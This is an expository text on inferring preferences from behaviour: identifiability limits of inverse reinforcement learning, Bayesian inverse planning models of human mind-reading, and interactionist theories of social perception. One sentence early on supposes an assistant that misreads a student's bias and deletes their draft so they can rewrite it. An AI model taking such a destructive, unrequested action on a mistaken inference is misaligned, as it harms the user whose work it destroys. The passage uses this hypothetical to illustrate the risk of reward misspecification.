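An observer who assumes the wrong planner may be unable to tell from the data. Suppose someone watches the hyperbolic discounter decide about the park every morning, knows that the effort has a value of -2, and assumes the person has no bias. The observer would infer from the 38 per cent that a visit is worth 1.5 instead of 3, and conclude that the park isn't worth the effort. After 10,000 mornings, the typical sampling error in this estimate is only 0.02. The estimate is wrong by more than 70 times that amount, yet the model still predicts the morning choices perfectly.

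Accounting for the wrong bias can be just as misleading. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoyed the late nights. An assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Steinhardt and Evans's boring-task example likewise shows that a model can predict nearly every action correctly and be completely wrong about the goal.

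Skalse and Abate worked out which errors about the choice rule are harmless. If the observer assumes the softmax rule and wants to rank all possible plans correctly, only the temperature can be wrong, because changing it just rescales the reward. An observer who needs only the best plan can use a related model, in which people weigh their options as if all their later choices would be perfect. The inference then still works if people actually follow a different rule, as long as that rule gives every action some chance and always makes the best action the most likely one. The hyperbolic discounter doesn't meet this condition, because they usually stay at home when going would be better. If the observer assumes that people are perfect maximisers, no error about the choice rule is harmless.

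Small errors about the discount factor or the dynamics can also be serious. Suppose the observer thinks $\gamma$ is 0.89 when it is 0.9. The original reward, 0 for both actions at home and 1 for both in the park, still gives the observed 71 per cent to the nearest point. So does a shaped reward of 0 for staying at home, 178 for moving to the park, −21 for staying there and −199 for moving back. The two rewards are equivalent at a discount factor of 0.89. At 0.9 their best plans differ, because going to the park and staying there is worth 9 under the first and −11 under the second, while staying at home is worth 0 under both. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least about half the maximum possible distance from the true one.

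This worst case depends on very large rewards that almost cancel, so an observer who limited the size of the rewards in advance could exclude it. Skalse and Abate also concede that their proof about small errors in the observed policy concerns only people who are close to indifferent. Such an error can reverse the inferred preference of someone who chooses the park 50.1 per cent of the time but appears to choose it 49.9 per cent of the time. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with a range of biases from behavioural psychology. Wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward there too, but the errors became smaller as the models improved.

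## Bayesian inverse planning as a model of how people read minds

People who see a friend walk to the park every day usually infer that the friend likes going there. The same behaviour would fit a friend who hates parks and reliably does what they hate, so people must rely on assumptions of their own to rule this out. Bayesian inverse planning is a theory of what those assumptions are and how people use them. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that people have a rough model of how a sensible agent acts, and use it to work back from others' actions to their goals.

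### From prior to verdict

An observer who reasons in this way starts with a *prior*, which is a probability for each combination of beliefs and desires that the person might have. A planning model then gives the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would act in each possible way, usually by the softmax rule. Once the person acts, Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(\text{beliefs, desires}\mid\text{actions})\ \propto\ P(\text{actions}\mid\text{beliefs, desires})\times P(\text{beliefs, desires}).$$

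The observer calculates the product on the right for every combination, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. These results are the *posterior*, the observer's probabilities after seeing the action.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains it. Suppose the shelf holds only cans of anchovies and cans of tuna, and Ben wants exactly one of the two. He mixes up the labels 10 per cent of the time, and he takes the can he believes contains what he wants 95 per cent of the time.

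If Ben wants anchovies, he can get them by reading the labels correctly and taking the can he intended, which has a probability of $0.9\times0.95=0.855$. He can also get them by mixing up the labels and then taking the can he didn't intend, which has a probability of $0.1\times0.05=0.005$. The total is 0.86. If he wants tuna, he can get anchovies by mixing up the labels and taking the can he intended ($0.1\times0.95=0.095$), or by reading the labels correctly and taking the can he didn't intend ($0.9\times0.05=0.045$), for a total of 0.14.

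An observer who thought at the start that there was a 20 per cent chance that Ben wanted anchovies now calculates

$$\frac{0.2\times0.86}{0.2\times0.86+0.8\times0.14}=\frac{0.172}{0.284}\approx0.61.$$

Another observer knows that Ben has never liked anchovies and starts at 5 per cent. For this observer the answer is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.86}{0.05\times0.86+0.95\times0.14}=\frac{0.043}{0.176}\approx0.24.$$

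Both observers saw the same purchase and used the same model of how Ben shops, but one concluded that he probably wanted anchovies and the other that he probably didn't. Splitting the totals into their parts also shows what each concluded about Ben's beliefs.

| Explanation of the purchase | Starting at 20% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wants anchovies and read the labels correctly | 60% | 24% |
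| Wants anchovies, mixed up the labels and grabbed the wrong can | under 1% | under 1% |
| Wants tuna and mixed up the labels | 27% | 51% |
| Wants tuna, read the labels correctly and grabbed the wrong can | 13% | 24% |

The observer who knows Ben's tastes thinks a false belief is the most likely explanation for his choice. De Font-Reaulx similarly argues that knowing Ben hates anchovies gives an observer evidence that he chose by mistake.

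Further purchases would bring the two observers' estimates closer together. If Ben reads the labels afresh on every visit, each can of anchovies he buys multiplies the odds that he wants them by $0.86/0.14$, or about 6.1. After three cans in a row, the sceptical observer puts the probability that he wants anchovies at 92 per cent, and the other observer puts it at 98.

### Guessing where a circle is going

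In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern by showing participants a small circle moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the circle was an intelligent alien that couldn't pass through walls. In the first two experiments, three letters in the maze marked its possible goals. In the planning model, each step carries a penalty until the alien reaches its goal, so it tends to take short routes, with some softmax noise. The alien can see the whole maze, so it has no false beliefs about it and observers need to infer only its goal.

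In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips that paused partway along a path, and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths to a single goal, and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with three inverse planning models, which differed in the kinds of goal they allowed, and with a simpler rule that used only the latest movement. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

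| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row represents *cue-based* models, which explain judgements about others by simple features of how they move. The cue here is direction, and the rule is that the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. This rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because on most paths the latest step and the whole route point to the same goal.

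The planning model and the direction rule made different predictions when the wall in the maze had a gap. If the alien walked around the wall and its next few steps led equally towards A and B, the direction rule rated the two goals about equally likely. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien that wanted B could have saved time by going through the gap. When the wall was solid, people could infer much less from the same walk. The movement was identical in both cases, so no cue in the movement alone can explain the difference. People were taking into account a route that the alien had not used, as a planning model does.

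The comparison is weaker evidence against cue-based explanations in general. Baker and colleagues wrote the direction rule as an extreme version of their own changing-goal model, in which the alien may pick a new goal after every step. The rule's poorer performance shows that people remember the earlier part of the path and pay attention to the layout. A richer set of cues that included the layout would have been harder to beat.

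The third experiment dealt with the problem that an observer can explain any path, however odd, by supposing that the alien wanted to visit every square along it. Bayes' rule penalises such explanations because the prior spreads its probability over a vast number of possible stops, leaving little for any particular one. A stop becomes credible when the detour is long, or when several paths from different starting places pass through the same square. People's predictions followed both patterns closely. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to simplicity doesn't apply here, because the model compares goals while holding the planner fixed. For the same reason, the model's preference for simple goals can't settle doubts about the planner.

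No single model best matched people's judgements in all three experiments, so people seem to use different ideas of what a goal is in different settings. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Baker (2012) calculated which idea best explained all the paths in each experiment taken together. In the first two experiments it was a changing goal, and in the third it was a goal with a stop. These ideas were also the ones that best matched people's judgements, which suggests that people may also infer what kinds of goal to consider.

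People's assumptions about noise also varied between experiments. The best-fitting temperature was 0.5 in the first experiment, 2 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have contributed, because participants in the second experiment were told that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. Since the temperature sets the scale of the inferred preferences, people who expect more noise will infer stronger preferences from the same choices.

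### Seeing beliefs and desires together

Outside the maze, people often act without knowing everything that matters to them. Baker's example is Harold, a student who walks across campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the returns box. How an observer explains the walk depends on the day, the time and what Harold is carrying.

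Baker built an experiment around a similar case. A hungry student walks across a campus where three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) use two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck from the start, but a building hides the other space. Suppose the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one.

If we ignore noise, walking past the Korean truck shows that it isn't the student's favourite, and going back shows that the student prefers it to the Lebanese one. Only one of the six possible rankings fits both facts: Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third. To infer that the student's favourite is a truck that never appears, an observer must assume the student believed the Mexican truck might be behind the building.

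The walk reveals the ranking but not how strong the preference or the belief was. If looking behind the building costs the student 1, and $b$ is the probability they gave to finding the Mexican truck there, the detour is worthwhile when

$$b\,\big[u(\text{Mexican})-u(\text{Korean})\big]>1.$$

A student had to value the Mexican truck above the Korean one by more than 2 if they thought the chances were even, and by more than 10 if they thought the chance was one in ten. This is the same trade-off as at the café's two counters.

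Baker's model assumes the student plans without being able to see the whole campus. The student starts with a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as new parts of the campus come into view, and weighs the effort of looking against the chance of a better lunch. Participants rated how much the student wanted each truck and what the student had believed about the hidden space. The full model matched their ratings substantially better than two reduced versions, one that inferred desires without modelling beliefs and one that inferred beliefs without modelling what the student saw along the way. In 2017 Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a fuller version that also covered percepts (what the agent has seen) and compared its inferences with people's in the same way.

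### Costs and rewards

A related theory focuses on how people weigh rewards against costs. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that from an early age people assume others choose the plan with the greatest reward minus cost. Observers then use Bayes' rule, with a prior over both costs and rewards, to infer these from what others do.

The theory predicts that an observer should learn much more from some choices than from others. Suppose an orange could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to someone, with effort measured on the same scale. If they climb to a high shelf for it, which takes 8 units of effort, it must be worth at least 8 to them. If they take it from the table, which takes 1 unit, it could be worth anything from 1 to 10. Refusals are more informative when the orange is easy to reach. Someone who won't take it from the table values it at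 less than 1, but someone who won't climb for it may value it at anything up to 8.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that young children reason this way. They showed five-year-olds a puppet who chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet took each treat once, so counting choices gives a tie, but the children recognised that he preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked them equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one who preferred crackers, though neither had tried to climb.

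Even two-year-olds took effort into account. They saw one puppet make a toy play music at the first attempt and another succeed only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, since refusing is more excusable when helping takes more effort.

In one of the two experiments with crackers and cookies, the children knew the costs and inferred the preference, and in the other they knew the preferences and inferred the cost. When an observer knows neither, a refusal to climb could mean that the person dislikes crackers or is bad at climbing. People then rely on general knowledge, for example that longer walks take more effort and that two cookies are better than one.

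People also rely on a default assumption about where rewards come from. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that an action can be enjoyable and its outcome unpleasant, so several combinations of costs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. They suggest that people first assume that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other combinations only when this one fails. In the home-and-park world, an observer with this default would first assume they were watching the original person, who likes being in the park, rather than the hill-walker, who enjoys the walk down. Since the original person's reward explains the open-road record perfectly, the observer would never have a reason to consider the hill-walker, and would misjudge anyone who was one.

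### What the correlations measure

All these correlations measure how closely a model's judgements match people's. They can't show that either is right about the agent, because the agent is a circle in a maze and has no mind. The experimenters drew its path and told participants to treat it as an intelligent being. If people and the model shared a mistaken assumption about how agents behave, the correlation could still be 0.97.

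Baker describes everyday understanding as "explanation by rationalization", in which people credit others with whatever mental states make their behaviour look most sensible. This doesn't require the others to be rational. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues likewise present their theory as an account of how people think others decide, and compare it to intuitive physics, which is wrong in detail but good enough for catching a ball.

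They argue that this everyday psychology is right at its core, because people understand each other correctly more often than not. That is plausible for reaching, walking and choosing snacks, where others soon correct a bad guess. They also suggest that it may go wrong when someone fails to help with an easy task. People tend to conclude that the person doesn't care, but that person may have wanted to help and planned badly.

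Researchers also adjust these models to match human judgement more closely. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, modelled how people judge whether someone cares about others from the snacks they leave behind. In an initial version, two snacks were always worth the sum of their separate values, so someone who didn't know what the next person liked was equally considerate whether they left two cupcakes or a cupcake and a doughnut. Earlier studies had found that people think it more considerate to leave a choice, so Davis and colleagues added the assumption that a second cupcake is worth less than the first. If each first snack is worth 1 on average and a second of the same kind 0.5, the mixed pair is worth 2 and the matching pair 1.5. This is a sensible way to improve a model of what people assume, but fitting the model to people's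 judgements gives no independent evidence that those judgements are correct.

We also can't tell from the correlations how observers reach their judgements. Baker's models describe an ideal observer with unlimited computing power, and people might reach similar answers by a shortcut. They might use an explicit theory of how minds work, or imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own ability to plan. Baker considers the models compatible with both. Interactionists doubt that people need to infer hidden mental states at all in most everyday encounters.

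### Why the prior odds survive

Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed, meaning that the evidence does not determine a unique answer, and say that solving it takes strong prior knowledge. Bayes' rule shows exactly how much work this knowledge does. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two hypotheses about a person, each covering the person's reward, beliefs and planner, and let $D$ be everything the observer has seen. Dividing Bayes' rule for one hypothesis by Bayes' rule for the other gives

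$$\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)}\times\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

If the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, each possible $D$ has the same probability under both. The first fraction on the right is then 1 whatever the person does, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however many observations are made.

The same reasoning applies to larger sets. If $E$ is a set of observationally equivalent hypotheses and $h$ is one of them, then

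$$P(h\mid D)=P(E\mid D)\times\frac{P(h)}{P(E)}.$$

The evidence can raise or lower the probability of the whole set, but the prior alone decides how the members share it.

In the example of Ben's shopping, three cans of anchovies convinced even the sceptical observer, but only because both observers assumed that Ben mixes up the labels 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a third observer also considers that Ben may have learned the two words the wrong way round, so that he mixes up the labels 90 per cent of the time. If this Ben wants tuna, he takes anchovies with a probability of $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$, the same as a Ben who wants anchovies and mixes up the labels 10 per cent of the time.

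Suppose the third observer starts with a probability of 5 per cent that Ben wants anchovies and reads well, 94 per cent that he wants tuna and reads well, and 1 per cent that he wants tuna and has the words reversed. If Ben then takes anchovies on 86 per cent of his visits, the probability of the second hypothesis soon falls to almost nothing. The other two predict the same choices, so their odds stay at five to one, and the observer ends up 83 per cent sure that Ben wants anchovies and never becomes any surer. An observer who started out thinking these two equally likely would end up at 50 per cent. Asking Ben to read the labels aloud could separate them, because they predict different answers, but that would be a different kind of evidence from his choices.

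The result covers all the equivalent rewards and planners in the earlier sections. Someone who starts out believing that the original person's tastes are nine times as common as the hill-walker's will still believe it after watching 10,000 trips on the open road. They will be 90 per cent confident that each person who behaves this way has the original person's tastes, even when that person is a hill-walker. If the nine-to-one ratio is correct, they will be right about people's tastes nine times out of ten. But they can't learn the ratio by watching more people on the open road, since the two kinds of person act alike there.

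Negated planners are a more extreme case because the standard models exclude them altogether. These models give a planner with a negative temperature a prior probability of zero, so no observed behaviour can raise that probability. They exclude such planners by assuming rationality, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Inverse planning therefore explains how people can reach a confident verdict when behaviour fits several explanations equally well, because their priors and their idea of a sensible planner already favour one of them.

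### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx argues that this kind of reasoning can extend to preferences people never have a chance to act on. Most people would much rather not have a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever done anything that shows it. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin shares this preference. The confidence comes from knowing what scorpions do and from other values the cousin presumably has, such as staying healthy.

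The proposal is that many values are instrumental, meaning that people value one thing because they think it will bring about another. An observer who knows some of a person's values and beliefs can therefore work out more values without seeing any more behaviour. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value $V(o)$ of an outcome $o$. It starts with the value $r(o)$ that the outcome has in itself and adds its expected effect on each other outcome $x$ that the person cares about. In its simple form, that effect comes to

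$$\text{Impact}(o,x)=\big[V(x)-V(\text{not }x)\big]\times\big[P(x\mid o)-P(x\mid\text{not }o)\big],$$

where the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose Miriam values avoiding flu at 10, and believes that a vaccination would raise her chance of avoiding it from 80 to 95 per cent. If she doesn't care about vaccination in itself, it is worth $10\times0.15=1.5$ to her.

De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss these links. If Miriam gets vaccinated, an algorithm may infer that she finds vaccination itself rewarding, which reveals nothing about her attitude to flu. This can happen, as it did with the logarithmic reward in the home-and-park world, although the formalism distinguishes an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to.

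The inference from basic values to instrumental ones is sound when the observer knows the person's beliefs. The observer can use it to predict what people would want in situations that nobody has ever been in, which correlations in past data can't do reliably. It also explains why people can predict that almost anyone would want to avoid a new kind of catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx concludes that an AI system with such a model should be able to infer the normal human attitude to large catastrophes easily.

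Inferring a basic value from an instrumental one is much less secure than the reverse. Suppose the observer has established that vaccination is worth 1.5 to Miriam. She may value avoiding flu at 10 and believe that the vaccine lowers her risk by 15 percentage points, or value it at 50 and believe that the vaccine lowers her risk by 3 points. Or she may not mind flu at all, and value vaccination in itself at 1.5 because she thinks it is a civic duty. A pill that she believes would remove the whole 20 per cent risk would be worth 2 to her in the first case, 10 in the second and nothing in the third. The observer can use the links between her values to reason about a new choice, but the original ambiguity remains, and in this example it grows.

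The formula also needs a starting value for everything that people care about for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, arguing that they have a rational structure and that neuroscience studies support this claim. But a person whose values are all connected could still have many basic ones, and no instrumental link would show how much they value friendship compared with music. This hardly matters in the scorpion example, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values and offers nothing in return. It would be harder to predict whether someone would want a new technology that made people safer but less private, because that depends on how much weight they give to each.

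De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a helper should act on values that rest on false beliefs. For example, someone may value smoking only because they think it is harmless. The formula gives one value for smoking with the smoker's own probabilities and another with accurate ones.

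## Interactionist accounts of social perception

Inverse planning models treat the observer as a spectator who, for example, watches a student cross a campus and infers the beliefs and desires behind the walk. Interactionists think people are seldom in this position. They hold that social understanding rests largely on perception and live interaction rather than on inferring hidden mental states. Two versions of this view have been especially influential. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that people can often perceive what others feel and intend. The cognitive scientists Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo argue that people make sense of a situation together, by interacting.

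### The spectator and the hidden mind

In *Understanding Others*, Gallagher opposes two older theories of how people understand other minds. According to *theory theory*, we apply general knowledge about minds, such as the rule that people who suffer an injustice tend to be angry. According to *simulation theory*, we imagine ourselves in the other person's position and attribute to them what we would think or feel. Gallagher objects that both theories assume minds are hidden behind behaviour and have to be inferred. Both also assume that we normally observe other people from the outside. Inverse planning makes the same two assumptions.

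The standard test of whether children understand false beliefs illustrates Gallagher's point. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while three-year-olds tend to choose the box. The child only observes Sally and Anne, who are sometimes puppets, but interacts with the experimenter. Even the three-year-olds who fail generally understand what the experimenter wants them to do. Social neuroscience has also treated participants mostly as passive observers, according to *The interplay of neural networks enabling social interaction*, a plan for a study of empathy and theory of mind.

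Gallagher also argues from experience that, in ordinary dealings with other people, we rarely notice ourselves forming hypotheses about their beliefs or trying to predict what they will do. This is a fair objection to the view that we constantly and consciously theorise or simulate. It doesn't affect Baker's models of inverse planning, which leave open how observers reach their conclusions.

### Perceiving what someone feels or intends

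Gallagher's alternative is *direct perception*, the view that we can perceive people's feelings and intentions in their posture, movements, facial expressions, gestures, tone of voice and actions. He quotes the philosopher Max Scheler, who wrote that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with a person's joy in their laughter and their shame in their blushing. In *Direct perception in the intersubjective context* (2008), Gallagher contrasts this view with theories on which understanding others always requires more than perception. He compares direct perception to recognising your own car. You see your car without first seeing a red mass of a certain shape and working out what it is. In the same way, you can see that a frowning friend is angry.

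Gallagher accepts that behaviour is often ambiguous, that people hide their thoughts and that perception can mislead us. He claims only that in most everyday encounters, perception gives us much of what we need to understand other people.

Much of that information comes from the situation. On Gallagher's account, if you see someone reach for keys near a locked door, you can tell what they intend from the door, the keys and their posture as much as from any assumption about their mind. In a shop, you can see at once who the cashier is and what they are doing, which is usually all a customer needs to know. Experience, cultural norms and familiar stories about how people behave in such places also shape what you perceive.

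Infants acquire these skills in two stages, a distinction Gallagher takes from the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen. In the first, *primary intersubjectivity*, they respond to other people's faces, voices and movements. By five to seven months they can match the emotion in a voice to the emotion in a face, and at nine months they follow another person's gaze. *Secondary intersubjectivity* begins at around one year, when they start to connect people's actions with the things around them. A child of 9 to 14 months looks back and forth between an object and an adult to check that they are both still attending to it. By 18 months, a child who sees an adult struggle with a toy will pick it up and show the adult how it works.

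These findings show that children respond sensibly to what others are trying to do long before they can pass the test with Sally's marble. It is harder to say whether the children infer anything. In one experiment, 15-month-olds seemed surprised when a person's behaviour didn't fit what that person had and hadn't seen. The experimenters concluded that the infants were tracking a false belief. Gallagher thinks the infants may only have perceived what the person was about to do, given who had seen which events. Both accounts predict surprise at the same moment, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

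Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, argue that direct perception doesn't compete with the older theories. Several supporters of those theories agree that we often directly see that someone is pleased or hear what they mean. An experience can be immediate even though a lot of unconscious processing produces it. Recognising your car takes no conscious effort, but it depends on stored information about what your car looks like. The processing that lets you see a friend's anger could likewise draw on general knowledge about people, or on a simulation.

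To disagree with the older theories, then, Gallagher has to deny that such unconscious inferences take place, and he can't tell from experience whether they do. Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2012) reply in *The interactive brain hypothesis* that nobody should assume that they do either. A person may interpret a friend's behaviour correctly without any part of the brain itself interpreting it. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't explain what the brain does instead.

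Pierre Jacob's *The Direct-Perception Model of Empathy* (2011) poses a dilemma for supporters of direct perception. If a person's behaviour is enough by itself to reveal a goal or an emotion, then having the goal or emotion seems to amount to behaving in that way. This is behaviourism, which few people now accept. If the behaviour isn't enough, observers must be relying on assumptions about the context. Gallagher's example of the keys fits the second option. The same reach could begin unlocking the door, putting the keys away or handing them to a guest, and the observer uses the surroundings to tell which. Gallagher calls this perception because the observer sees the action and its setting as a whole. Jacob would say that the observer has assumed something about how people act in such settings.

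### How much a grasp reveals

Some intentions affect the movement itself. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Andrea Cavallo, Cristina Becchio and colleagues recorded people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour from it. The two kinds of reach differed slightly before the hand touched the bottle. Observers who saw only the reach could tell the intentions apart better than chance, and did better when the differences were more pronounced, though they used only some of the available clues.

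The experiment is good evidence that such intentions aren't completely hidden, but an inverse planner could use the same clues. As with Ben's can of anchovies, the observer's conclusion would also depend on what they already expected. A turn of the wrist that slightly suggests pouring would be convincing if the person were a host whose guests had empty glasses, but would hardly matter if they were alone with no glass in sight.

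Observers in this experiment also chose between only two intentions, both about what the person was going to do next. Someone who reaches for a bottle to fill a guest's glass may be generous, may be hoping for a favour, or may only be doing their job as a waiter. The study didn't test whether a grasp reveals the lasting preferences behind an action.

Jacob and Marc Jeannerod had described an extreme case in *The Motor Theory of Social Cognition* (2005). Dr Jekyll, a surgeon, operates on anaesthetised patients to cure them. Mr Hyde makes exactly the same cuts on people who are awake, because he enjoys their pain. The two men can't be told apart by how they move the scalpel. A supporter of direct perception can reply that the situation distinguishes them, since Hyde's victims are screaming. But a third surgeon might use an anaesthetic, work in a hospital and cure patients, all for the pleasure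 of cutting people open. This surgeon's movements and surroundings would be the same as Dr Jekyll's, although the two want different things.

### Making sense together

De Jaegher and Di Paolo think Gallagher hasn't gone far enough, because a person who perceives someone's anger might still be only observing. *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007) starts from the idea that what an organism perceives already matters to it, rather than being a neutral fact to which it later attaches a value. What it perceives also depends on what it does. A sponge feels soft, for example, because of how it gives way when a hand squeezes it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this activity *sense-making*. In *participatory sense-making*, two people who interact affect each other's sense-making, and may come to understand things that neither could have understood alone.

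The theory depends on *coordination*, which De Jaegher and Di Paolo use to mean a non-accidental match between people's behaviour. An adult and a small child out for a walk stay roughly together because the adult slows down now and then and the child skips a step or two. Coordination takes little thought and can be hard to avoid. In one experiment, pairs of people swung handheld pendulums and tried not to fall into the same rhythm. They succeeded when they couldn't see each other, but tended to synchronise when they could.

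An interaction can continue against the wishes of everyone in it. Di Paolo and De Jaegher give the example of two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Both want to get past, but they are stuck because of the timing of their steps as each responds to the other, not because of anything either intends.

De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher turned this idea into a definition in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (2010), and Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues quote it in full in *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (2016). Social interaction, on this definition, is "a co-regulated coupling between at least two autonomous agents", where coupling means that each agent's behaviour depends on the other's. Two conditions must also hold. The coupling and the agents' regulation of it must affect each other so that the interaction sustains itself, and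 the agents must remain autonomous, though the interaction may give them more or less freedom than they had before. The two people in the corridor meet both conditions, but someone watching a stranger through a window does not, because the stranger's behaviour doesn't depend on the watcher's.

Studies of infants suggest that this dependence matters to people from an early age. Babies become distressed when a mother who has been playing with them suddenly goes still and expressionless. Direct perception can explain this, since the mother's face no longer expresses anything. De Jaegher and Di Paolo think it can't explain the result of an experiment that Lynne Murray and Trevarthen published in 1985. Mothers and babies played over a live video link, and then the researchers replaced the video of the mothers with recordings from a few minutes earlier. The mothers' faces were as expressive as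 before, but they no longer responded to what the babies did, and the babies became upset.

Later attempts to repeat this result had mixed success. Philippe Rochat and colleagues found no clear difference in how babies responded to live and replayed mothers in *Are Young Infants Sensitive to Interpersonal Contingency?* (1998), whereas Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues did find one in *Expectancies for Social Contingency in 2-Month-Olds* (1999). If the effect is real, it shows that babies notice whether someone is responding to them. They could notice this by taking part in an exchange that breaks down, as De Jaegher and Di Paolo suppose, or by individually tracking how often their own actions get a response. Either way, the experiment does not test whether the babies know what their mothers want.

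### Three roles for interaction

De Jaegher and colleagues distinguish three roles that interaction can play in social understanding: contextual, enabling and constitutive. Di Paolo and De Jaegher explain the first two with a jigsaw puzzle. The lighting in the room is *contextual*, because it affects how quickly someone solves the puzzle but doesn't determine the solution. Good enough eyesight is *enabling*, because nobody could do the puzzle by sight without it. A *constitutive* factor is part of the activity itself, just as fitting the pieces together is part of solving the puzzle.

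Suppose a woman wants to know whether her brother is upset. If talking to him makes it easier to tell, as better lighting helps with a jigsaw, the interaction is contextual. If she needed years of dealing with other people as a child before she could recognise that anyone was upset, those past interactions were enabling. Hardly anyone disputes these two roles. Overgaard and Michael point out that both older theories already give social interaction an important part in how children learn to read minds.

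The constitutive role is the controversial one, because it implies that some social understanding doesn't happen entirely within either person. For example, two people in a dark room might find each other by reaching out and responding to each other's touch. The exchange of touches would be part of how they recognise each other, as well as a source of evidence. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's main evidence that this can happen is an experiment that recreates such an encounter in a very simple form.

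### Finding someone on an invisible line

*Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009) reports the experiment, known as *perceptual crossing*, and *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes its design in detail. Ten pairs of people took part, blindfolded and in separate rooms. Each person used a computer mouse to move along an invisible 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever they touched something on the line, a device pressed small pins against one of their fingers.

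Each person could meet their partner, a fixed object, or a lure that copied the partner's every movement from 50 pixels away. All three felt exactly the same. When the two people met, both felt the pins, but when one person met the other's lure, only the first person felt them. The experimenters asked participants to click the mouse whenever they thought they had met their partner, but didn't explain how the lure moved.

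| | Partner | Moving lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks followed contact with the partner, but participants clicked on the partner more often than on the lure only because they met the partner more often. For each contact, they were about as likely to click on the lure as on the partner (last row). They could tell moving things from fixed ones, but not a person from a copy of that person's movements.

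Lenay and Stewart explain this by the participants' shared habit of turning back after a contact to find it again. When two partners meet, both turn back, so they keep meeting. Someone who meets the lure also turns back, but the partner has felt nothing and moves on, taking the lure along. The two people therefore stay together without either recognising the other.

Interactionists conclude that the interaction solved a problem that neither person could solve alone. Critics reply that the interaction only brought the partners together, while each click still expressed one person's judgement. The figures support the critics on this point. The partner accounted for 78 per cent of contacts with moving things and 74 per cent of the clicks that followed those contacts. A participant who clicked at random after touching something that moved would have done just as well. The experiment shows that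 two people can find each other through interaction alone. Someone who thinks that social understanding requires a judgement about the other person can accept this result and still deny that interaction is constitutive of social understanding.

Later experiments tried to bring the individual's judgement into the interaction. Lenay and Stewart gave each of the three things its own sound (a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell) and afterwards asked 20 people which sound belonged to which thing. They got all three right in 60 of 80 sessions, whereas a random guess would be right one time in six. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, object that a participant could have succeeded just by noticing which moving sound occurred most often.

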